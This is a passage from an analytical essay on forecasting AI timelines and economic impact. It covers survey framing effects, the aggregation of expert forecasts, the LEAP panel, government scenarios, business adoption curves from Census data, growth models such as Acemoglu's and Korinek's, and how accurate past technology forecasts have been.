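In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point at 2040, while those given fixed years put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, and it would have been a decade later if the team had asked only about fixed years. This framing effect has appeared in every round that Grace and colleagues examined.

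The online essay *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* concludes that the respondents are not answering from a consistent picture of the future. That seems right, because few researchers have reason to work out a full probability curve before they are surveyed, and the numbers in the question may suggest what a reasonable answer looks like. A question that lists 10, 20 and 40 years gives respondents different starting figures than one that lists 10%, 50% and 90%.

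This casts more doubt on the exact date than on the trend between surveys. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Differences in wording couldn't have caused the shift, since both surveys used both versions of the question.

### Why every task comes decades before every job

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. The definitions don't explain the gap, since both leave aside whether employers would adopt the machines and exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury.

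Grace and colleagues point out two differences in how the survey presented the questions, either of which could have contributed. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

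The first difference probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose respondents thought there was a 20% chance that a disaster would permanently prevent full automation. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance without a disaster would have to reach 62.5%. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches that level around 2070, which would account for about a third of the 69-year gap.

The second difference may matter more, though nobody has tested it separately. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate is likely to have a difficult example in mind. "Every task" is logically just as demanding, but respondents could easily read it as "most tasks I can think of". The 2042 date is too early for machines that can do literally everything if respondents read the question that way, and 2098 is too late if they let doubts about public acceptance affect their answers on jobs.

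The surveys also provide a third way to estimate the date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If a field has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it needs another twenty at the same pace. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This slightly supports the earlier date, but the same people supplied both estimates, and the calculation assumes a constant pace even though most of them said they had seen progress accelerate.

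### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts draw a smooth curve through them, then combine everyone's curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) repeated both steps with the 2023 data to see how much the results depended on how the curves were drawn and combined.

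AI Impacts had used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. A more flexible curve barely changed the combined result, however. Portfolio gives the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059, while the original paper gives 2060, and a change of curve could explain the one-year difference.

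The method of combining the curves matters far more. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents give huge numbers. In 2023, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 1,310, while the median was 20. For full automation, the mean was about 784,000 years.

AI Impacts averages the experts' probabilities for each year rather than taking the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some date at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. Their average is 33% and their median is 10%. The two highest estimates raise the average, but the median would still be 10% if both were only 20%. The average is usually higher than the median for early dates, when most experts give low probabilities and a few give high ones. It is usually lower for late dates, because a few sceptics still give low probabilities and pull it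 down.

| 2023 answers included | How combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour | Average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row is Adamczewski's preferred summary. (His reanalysis puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110, while the published paper has 2116.) He pools the two questions because they describe nearly the same event, and he found that others had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later one. But the pooled date of 2073 is no more objective than 2047. It is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better way to combine them.

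There is also a case for taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is more sensitive to very small probabilities. If one expert's estimate falls from 1% to 0.1% while another's stays at 10%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%, expressed as a probability. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method directly because many of the fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that a single one determined the result. The method would also give overconfident people more influence.

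He makes a stronger case when he asks for the spread of opinion to appear beside any date. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave probabilities below 1% and another quarter gave probabilities above 60%, so the combined estimate of 20% describes hardly anyone's view.

Other organisers try to bring experts closer to agreement before combining their answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three rounds with 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming no special effort to reduce the risks, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. They surely aren't independent, and the threshold for a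 catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, but the experts probably would not have given such a high figure if asked for the total. Discussion can help people correct mistakes, but the opinions it brings into agreement are no longer independent.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025, repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts surveys, because the institute can check whether individuals have changed their minds when the average forecast changes.

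In its round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would pass its strict AGI test, which requires a system to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The test compares AI with professionals as they were in 2025, so it doesn't become harder if AI tools make later workers better at their jobs.

The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%. The superforecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Their median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', which is a small difference compared with the 26 years between the experts' quartiles.

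Experts also estimated how large an effect AI would have by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, they gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

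Levels 9 and 10 together have a 35% chance by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other combines medians. But it suggests that many panelists expect AI to transform society before it passes the institute's strict AGI test, so reading 2050 as the start of major effects would misrepresent their views.

The same panel had rated AI on this scale nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their forecast by one level or less, but 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The small rise in the average was therefore the net result of larger changes in both directions.

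Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, METR's longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert did not expect that until 2030. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026 or answered each question without considering the other. The superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, which fits their own short-term forecast much better. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

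The median also leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Combining the two gives a spread about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range. An official who consults only one well-informed expert will miss the disagreement. In 2025, for example, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

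### Settling a question due in 2050

A forecaster needs to know what will count as a correct answer. This is easy for next year's benchmark scores, but AGI has no agreed test, so whoever writes the question must choose how to determine the outcome. They can specify tests, name a judge or let a group vote.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. They gave a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's panel gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The mid-century figure has roughly doubled, while the figure for 2100 has barely moved. Some of that change could come from the new definition and a different group of forecasters. The 2022 question also can't be settled as written for 2100, because it depends on Bostrom's judgement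 and he would be 127.

The panel's AGI question replaces the single judge with a majority vote, so one person's odd opinion can't decide the result. But LEAP is a three-year study and has no arrangement for its members to vote in 2050. The vote defines "AGI", but the institute will probably never score most of the answers.

Asking people to predict a vote has also led to a serious reporting error. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes, which are different quantities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The forecaster should answer 20% for rapid progress while believing that it has no chance.

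The two numbers match only under special conditions, for example if everyone will agree on which description fits and each forecaster gives the average share they expect. Even with such agreement, a forecaster who gives the median share would answer zero if there were a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for rapid progress and a 77% chance of no votes for it. After readers objected, the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. The critic titotal, who had also found the errors in the *AI 2027* model, published a full explanation. The later AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

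Metaculus relies on specified tests instead. Its best-known AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour conversation test against human judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, do well on a broad set of exam questions and solve most of a set of coding interview problems. Anyone can submit a forecast and update it at any time. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 it had moved up to 2031.

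Specified tests make the outcome easier to judge but can fail to measure the ability the question is about. An AI could do every office job and still fail because no robot could build the car. An AI could also pass all four tests and be unable to run a project for several months, since none of the tests lasts that long. Metaculus users are forecasting when AI will pass the last of these tests, so their date may be earlier or later than the arrival of AI that could replace most workers.

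None of these methods gives forecasters timely feedback on long-range forecasts. A forecaster who gets a benchmark wrong can adjust a month later, but may never find out about an error in a forecast for 2050. The institute's short-term questions partly address this by showing which panelists understand current progress, but they can't show whether those panelists are also good at judging the next quarter of a century.

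### Scenarios without probabilities

Organisations that need to plan for AI often prefer a set of possible futures to a single date. The OECD's February 2026 exercise has four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. Because the four paths cover the whole range, a forecaster could give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

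The UK Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios in 2023 and another five, for 2030, in June 2026. The 2023 scenarios varied how capable AI was, who owned it and controlled access to it, how safe it was, how widely people used it, and how well countries cooperated. They include one in which AI disrupts the workforce and another in which it disappoints. Each scenario combines several uncertainties to confront officials with a different problem.

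It is hard to assign probabilities to such a set of scenarios. Five uncertainties with two possible values each produce 32 combinations, and five scenarios cover only five of them. The 25 parameters CFG started with would produce more than 33 million combinations at two values each. Assigning 20% to each of five published scenarios would leave no probability for any other combination. The writers would first have to group every possible future under one of the scenarios, and many futures would fit none of them well.

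There are also practical reasons. If a government office gave mass unemployment a 30% chance, that number would probably get all the attention. The exercise is also meant to test whether a policy would still work if events went differently, and an unlikely scenario can be more useful for that than the expected one.

*AI 2027* took the opposite approach and tried to describe, month by month, the course of events its authors thought most plausible. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. Writing in this detail forces an author to say who learns what and when, which a curve on a graph can leave vague. It also lets readers compare the scenario with what actually happens, as Kokotajlo did when he judged that events were moving at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. But vivid details can make one path feel much more likely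 than it is.

The same group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and presents it as a strategy for avoiding catastrophe rather than a prediction, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). If governments ignored the plan, that would therefore not make it a failed forecast.

Both kinds of scenario depend on guesses about how people will behave, and there is no trend to extrapolate for that. Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. The typical answer was three months, and the audience thought the company would give up only a third of that lead to make its systems safer. They answered by a show of hands, so people could see how others were voting. This is very weak evidence, but a scenario writer has to assume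 some number.

Sarma and colleagues' case for planning without an agreed date is strongest where preparation takes years. A country that needs specialists to respond to an AI emergency can't wait until everyone accepts that the emergency is coming to start training them.

Planners who use scenarios still have to estimate probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if progress accelerated, but would be useless otherwise. Judged by expected cost, it is worth buying only if the chance of acceleration exceeds 5%. An official who receives four scenarios without probabilities must still decide whether the chance is above or below 5%, and may treat all four as equally likely without noticing. A rough estimate is enough, because any figure between 10% and 60% leads to the same decision. Experts who disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2065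 might still agree that the chance of acceleration falls within that range.

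## From capability to use and economic effect

An employer can go on paying people for years to do work that a machine could already do. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive therefore doesn't show when companies will use it or how much it will add to the economy. Those questions need separate forecasts, based on evidence about costs, laws and working habits as well as AI.

The cost of using an AI system depends on its reliability, because someone usually has to check its output. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes 15, and the employee redoes the task from scratch whenever the attempt has failed. If the AI succeeds half the time, the expected time is 15 + 0.5 × 60, or 45 minutes, a quarter less than without the AI. At 80% reliability, it is 27 minutes. But if checking takes 40 minutes, as it might for a long contract, an AI that succeeds half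 the time raises the expected time to 70 minutes, 10 more than without it.

Other delays have little to do with the quality of the AI. Regulators may require a qualified person to approve a diagnosis or a loan. A team that writes code twice as fast gains little if its company still releases software once a quarter. Automating work in kitchens and on building sites requires robots, which someone has to build and maintain. Serving each additional user also takes chips and electricity.

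*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, who cited slow and uneven adoption more often than any other reason for expecting modest growth. They compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a company can buy access to a language model in an afternoon, whereas a factory owner had to install motors and wiring. Reorganising work around the model may still take as long as it did with electricity.

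### Working out an adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few firms try them at first, then many copy the early users, and finally growth slows because the remaining firms have little use for them. The logistic formula for benchmark scores also works here, with the share of firms in place of the score and a ceiling that may be below 100%. If adoption follows it,

ln(share ÷ (ceiling − share))

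rises by the same amount every month.

US data on firms' AI use usually come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied, compiles the results. About 18% of firms used AI in December 2025 and about 22% in early August 2026.

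With a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm rose by 0.25, from −1.52 to −1.27. It reaches zero when half of all firms use AI, so it has to rise by another 1.27, about five times as much. At the same pace, that takes 40 months, which puts the halfway point in late 2029.

Small errors in the two readings can shift this date by years. Half of all firms would use AI by September 2028 if the true shares were 17% and 23%, but not until August 2033 if they were 19% and 21%. Errors of one percentage point are realistic. The reading fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February, although few firms can have given up AI in two weeks. Each firm answers only once every twelve weeks, so consecutive readings come from different firms.

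The share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% by early October. Projecting from those two readings moves the halfway point earlier, to the end of 2028, and a line fitted to all 24 surveys in between gives February 2029. Two more months of data and an earlier starting point moved the date by almost a year.

These dates also assume that every firm will eventually use AI. The next table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings, using the readings of 17.3% and 24.6%.

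| Share of firms that will ever use AI | Half of all firms use AI | Share using AI at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | December 2028 | 74% |
| 80% | March 2029 | 65% |
| 60% | December 2029 | 54% |
| 40% | Never | 39% |

The data can't yet show which ceiling is right. The highest ceiling implies that about 35% of firms will use AI in October 2027, and the lowest about 31%, a gap that noise in a few surveys could hide. A ceiling of 100% seems too high for this question, because a firm counts only if it has used AI in the past two weeks, and many small businesses may have no regular need for it. The ceiling could also rise as AI can do more kinds of work, in which case a curve fitted today would level off too early.

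Firms' own plans are a useful check over short periods. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms' plans the following winter implied 22% adoption within six months. By late July, adoption was 21.8%. Executives' predictions of workforce cuts over a similar period were inaccurate, perhaps because buying software is a simpler decision than eliminating jobs.

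### Two changes to the question

The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use twice in a year, so forecasters can't fit a single curve to all the answers. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". According to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, the share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The first result from the new question, which covered any business function, was 17.3%. That figure included firms that used AI only for tasks such as answering customers or drafting emails.

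The federal government also shut down from 1 October to 13 November 2025, and the Census Bureau collected no data during that time, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The two questions therefore never ran side by side, and nobody can say exactly how much of the jump came from the new wording. Joining the two series would imply that adoption rose seven points in two months. At that rate, half of all US firms would have been using AI by late August 2026, when the actual figure was about 23%.

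On the logarithmic scale, with a ceiling of 100%, the old and new measures of adoption both rose by about 0.50 a year. Changing the question seems to have raised the level without altering the trend, though two short series could agree by chance. The definition still affects the forecast date, because the old measure started from a lower level and would not reach 50% until early 2030.

The second change came on 19 October 2026, when the survey's questions began to refer to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the government formerly called it AI. An executive order had required federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Willison (2026) reported the new wording in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In the next survey, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes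 UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* stresses that nobody has established a link between these shifts and the new name.

Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The apparent pause in adoption therefore looks more like confusion about the question than a change in what firms were doing. The result two weeks later, 25.0%, also fits continued growth.

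### Many users, little use

Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national retailer. During the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In Willison's chart of averages up to early October 2026, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that most of the growth in AI use between December and May was among firms with 20 or more employees.

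Neither figure measures how much work AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

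The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better measure for economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues put this share at about 3% in 2024 for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). The median economist in their survey expected it to reach 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2050. Under that forecast, most US firms could be using AI at the end of 2030 even though 90% of working hours would not involve it.

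### Growth accounting

To turn use into an economic effect, economists often apply Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For small improvements,

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Both parts contain further estimates. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog article, writes the formula as the product of four terms: the share of tasks AI could do, the fraction of those tasks for which it is worth using, labour's share of costs, and the gain on each task.

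*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives the best-known calculation. It estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. It takes an average labour saving of 27% from experiments with early language models. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the automated tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the ten years.

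That is the total for ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. An earlier draft put the total at 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's blog post on that draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers not to mistake this for an extra 0.71 percentage points of annual growth, which the post itself considered plausible. Acemoglu thought the true total could be lower, under 0.55% in the draft, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and mark, while much other work depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

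Acemoglu's inputs date from a time when AI could do much less. Doubling the share of tasks, the share worth automating and the saving on each would multiply the result by eight, to 5.3% over ten years. That is about half a percentage point a year, slightly less than the IT boom of the late 1990s may have added. The executives in the four-country survey, most of whom had not yet seen a productivity gain from AI, expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% in three years, more than twice Acemoglu's total for ten.

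Other economists have reached higher figures with similar methods. According to a review by Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Their estimate is higher partly because they assumed that AI could profitably do a larger share of tasks. The top of that range is almost 20 times Acemoglu's estimate, but even that would not push growth far outside the range of the past century.

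### When machines also do the research

Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as a way to do existing tasks more cheaply. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out AI's most important effect, which is on research. It argues that even a mild change, such as more scientific fields advancing through heavy use of computing, could double productivity growth.

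Growth models show why automating research and labour together could matter so much more. In a standard model, output Y depends on productivity A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

The exponent a is less than 1, so adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do everything workers do, labour no longer limits production, and the equation becomes Y = A × K. Capital then grows according to

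growth of capital = share of output invested × A − share of capital that wears out

Suppose an economy has capital worth three times its yearly output, invests 25% of output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. A, here output per unit of capital, is then one-third, and the economy grows by 3.3% a year. If A doubles, growth rises to 11.7% a year, and if A quadruples, to 28%. In the standard model, doubling A raises the level of output, but growth then returns to its usual rate because labour is still scarce.

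If machines do the research too, A keeps rising, and it rises faster as the economy builds more machines. Growth then accelerates without limit in the equations. In the earlier model of AI research, which had a fixed stock of chips, acceleration depended on ideas not becoming harder to find too quickly. That condition is unnecessary here because higher output pays for more machines, which can make up for harder research.

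Lasting rapid growth depends on whether machines can replace people in practically all work, including research, construction and the manufacture of more machines. If each product needs a fixed amount of every task and people still have to do 10% of the work, output is ten times as high once every worker has moved into that 10%. It can't rise further without improvements in those remaining tasks. A tenfold increase over 20 years is 12% growth a year, but that growth then ends. By the same arithmetic, if AI did the 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate at no cost, output would rise by only about 5%.

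AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18% growth a year. At that rate, output would be more than five times as large after ten years. Korinek assumes AI that can do almost any job, and in his model wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. The two economists can accept each other's mathematics because they assume AI with very different capabilities.

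The models that produce explosive growth leave out many obstacles. According to Karger and colleagues' review, Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that such growth would occur by 2100 if developers built AI that could broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits or failures to control the AI might prevent it. The results of such models can also differ greatly from what people actually do, as GATE's investment figures did.

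### What five groups expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They paid experts $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took about eight hours. Only 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and location to make the sample resemble the economists they had invited.

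Respondents estimated the chances of three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and completes years of research in months or days.

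An AI system counted as having a capability only if it could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people. This definition already accounts for cost and reliability, so the usual barriers to adoption that remain are regulation, reorganisation and physical bottlenecks.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Yet their median forecast for US economic growth, taking all possibilities into account, was 2.5% a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the past five years. The economists were slightly more optimistic than official and private forecasters, who typically expected about 2.0% in the medium term and 1.7% in the long term.

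The median economist expected growth to 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, these average about 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. Because the rapid scenario has a weight of only 14%, the overall forecast is a poor guide to what the economists think very capable AI would do.

The survey also asked about that directly. The next table gives each group's median forecasts, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

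| Group | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49 after rapid progress | Labour-force participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The labour-force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, about 62% in early 2026. A fall to 55% would return it to a level from before women entered paid work in large numbers. The economists expected it to fall to 59.2% even with slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The further 4.2-point fall to 55% is about 11 million of the 270 million adults, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the rapid and slow scenarios could differ in other ways.

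The economists were more uncertain than their median forecasts show. When the researchers combined each person's full range of estimates, they found roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 in the rapid-progress scenario. The 80% range for growth to 2030 was also wider in that scenario, at 1.2–6.4% compared with 0.7–4.6% overall.

Growth of 3.5% is still surprisingly low for an economy that has had AI better than people at most tasks for almost 20 years. The economists cite slow adoption, ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, because a chart beside each question displayed those rates prominently. Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the caution came from economic judgement and how much from the chart. The survey also closed before most of the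 advances of 2026.

### Putting the projections in the same units

Published estimates of AI's economic effect are easy to misread because some give a total over many years and others an addition to each year's growth. Alexander Arnon's 2025 projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is a total, while an OECD study from the same year gives an annual rate. Karger and colleagues cite both, and the table lists them alongside Acemoglu's estimate and the survey.

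| Projection | What increases | Period | Published figure | Approximate addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | Ten years | 0.66% in total | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | US productivity and GDP | To 2035 | 1.5% in total | 0.15 points |
| Penn Wharton | US productivity and GDP | To 2075 | 3.7% in total | 0.07 points |
| OECD | Labour productivity in countries highly exposed to AI | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 points |
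| Karger and colleagues' economists | US GDP | 2045–49 | 3.5% growth after rapid progress, 2.5% overall | 1.0 point |

On the OECD's range, AI would raise labour productivity by 4–14% over ten years, at least two and a half times the Penn Wharton figure for 2035. The measures differ slightly because labour productivity, unlike TFP, also rises when workers get more equipment. In the Penn Wharton projection, most of the annual boost fades, and in the long run AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year. That makes sense if AI improves a limited set of tasks once, but the projection would be much too low if AI kept taking over new tasks.

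The survey's figure in the last row is a different kind of estimate. It assumes a scenario that the economists thought unlikely, and is measured against an overall forecast that already includes some benefit from AI.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. In 2023, for example, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast 2.8. Cunningham concluded that forecasters largely agree about how a given AI would affect the economy but disagree widely about what AI will be like.

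Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for 84% of the variance, disagreement about growth within the same scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur for only 0.3%. The results for growth in 2050 were similar, but for labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement within the same scenario rose to 40%.

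The pace of progress has a tiny share because the economists expected growth to differ by only about 1.3 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios, not because they agreed about the pace. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. But if one economist gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, with the rest on slow progress, their growth forecasts differ by only about half a point.

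Respondents may also have pictured different capabilities under the same scenario. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine AI slightly better than people while another imagines AI that improves itself every month. It also combines office work with robotics. Karger and colleagues say that respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics, but the researchers think the problem was small. They also capped extreme growth forecasts at 10% a year, which reduces the influence of the few who expected explosive growth.

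Cunningham's explanation fits the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek well, because Acemoglu considers AI that affects a twentieth of all tasks and Korinek considers AI that can do nearly everything. The survey is better evidence about mainstream economists, most of whom expect slow adoption and other bottlenecks to limit growth even if AI progresses rapidly. An early date for AGI would change their forecasts little, and much less than evidence that companies had reorganised quickly around capable AI and increased their output as a result.

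## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but researchers have scored hundreds of older forecasts that looked 10 to 33 years ahead. The success rates they report for technology forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that range comes from differences in how each team defined success, so a success rate means little without the definition behind it.

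### Technology forecasts old enough to check

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). About 45% passed, with an average rating of 2 or better. The experts gave good ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst.

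About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that these technologies were already getting better and cheaper by 1967, so the forecasters had a trend to extend. AI forecasters also have a long trend for computing hardware, but only a few years of data on time horizons or business adoption.

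Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. They described a separate list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list was more likely than that. Their book is ambiguous about how far they meant the lists as predictions, but if these were their real probabilities, their forecasts came true about half as often as they expected.

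In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. In a sample of about 300 forecasts, 38–39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allowed them a wider margin. Under the same rule, a forecast made in 2026 for 2030 could be off by about 14 months and still succeed, and one for 2050 could be off by about seven years.

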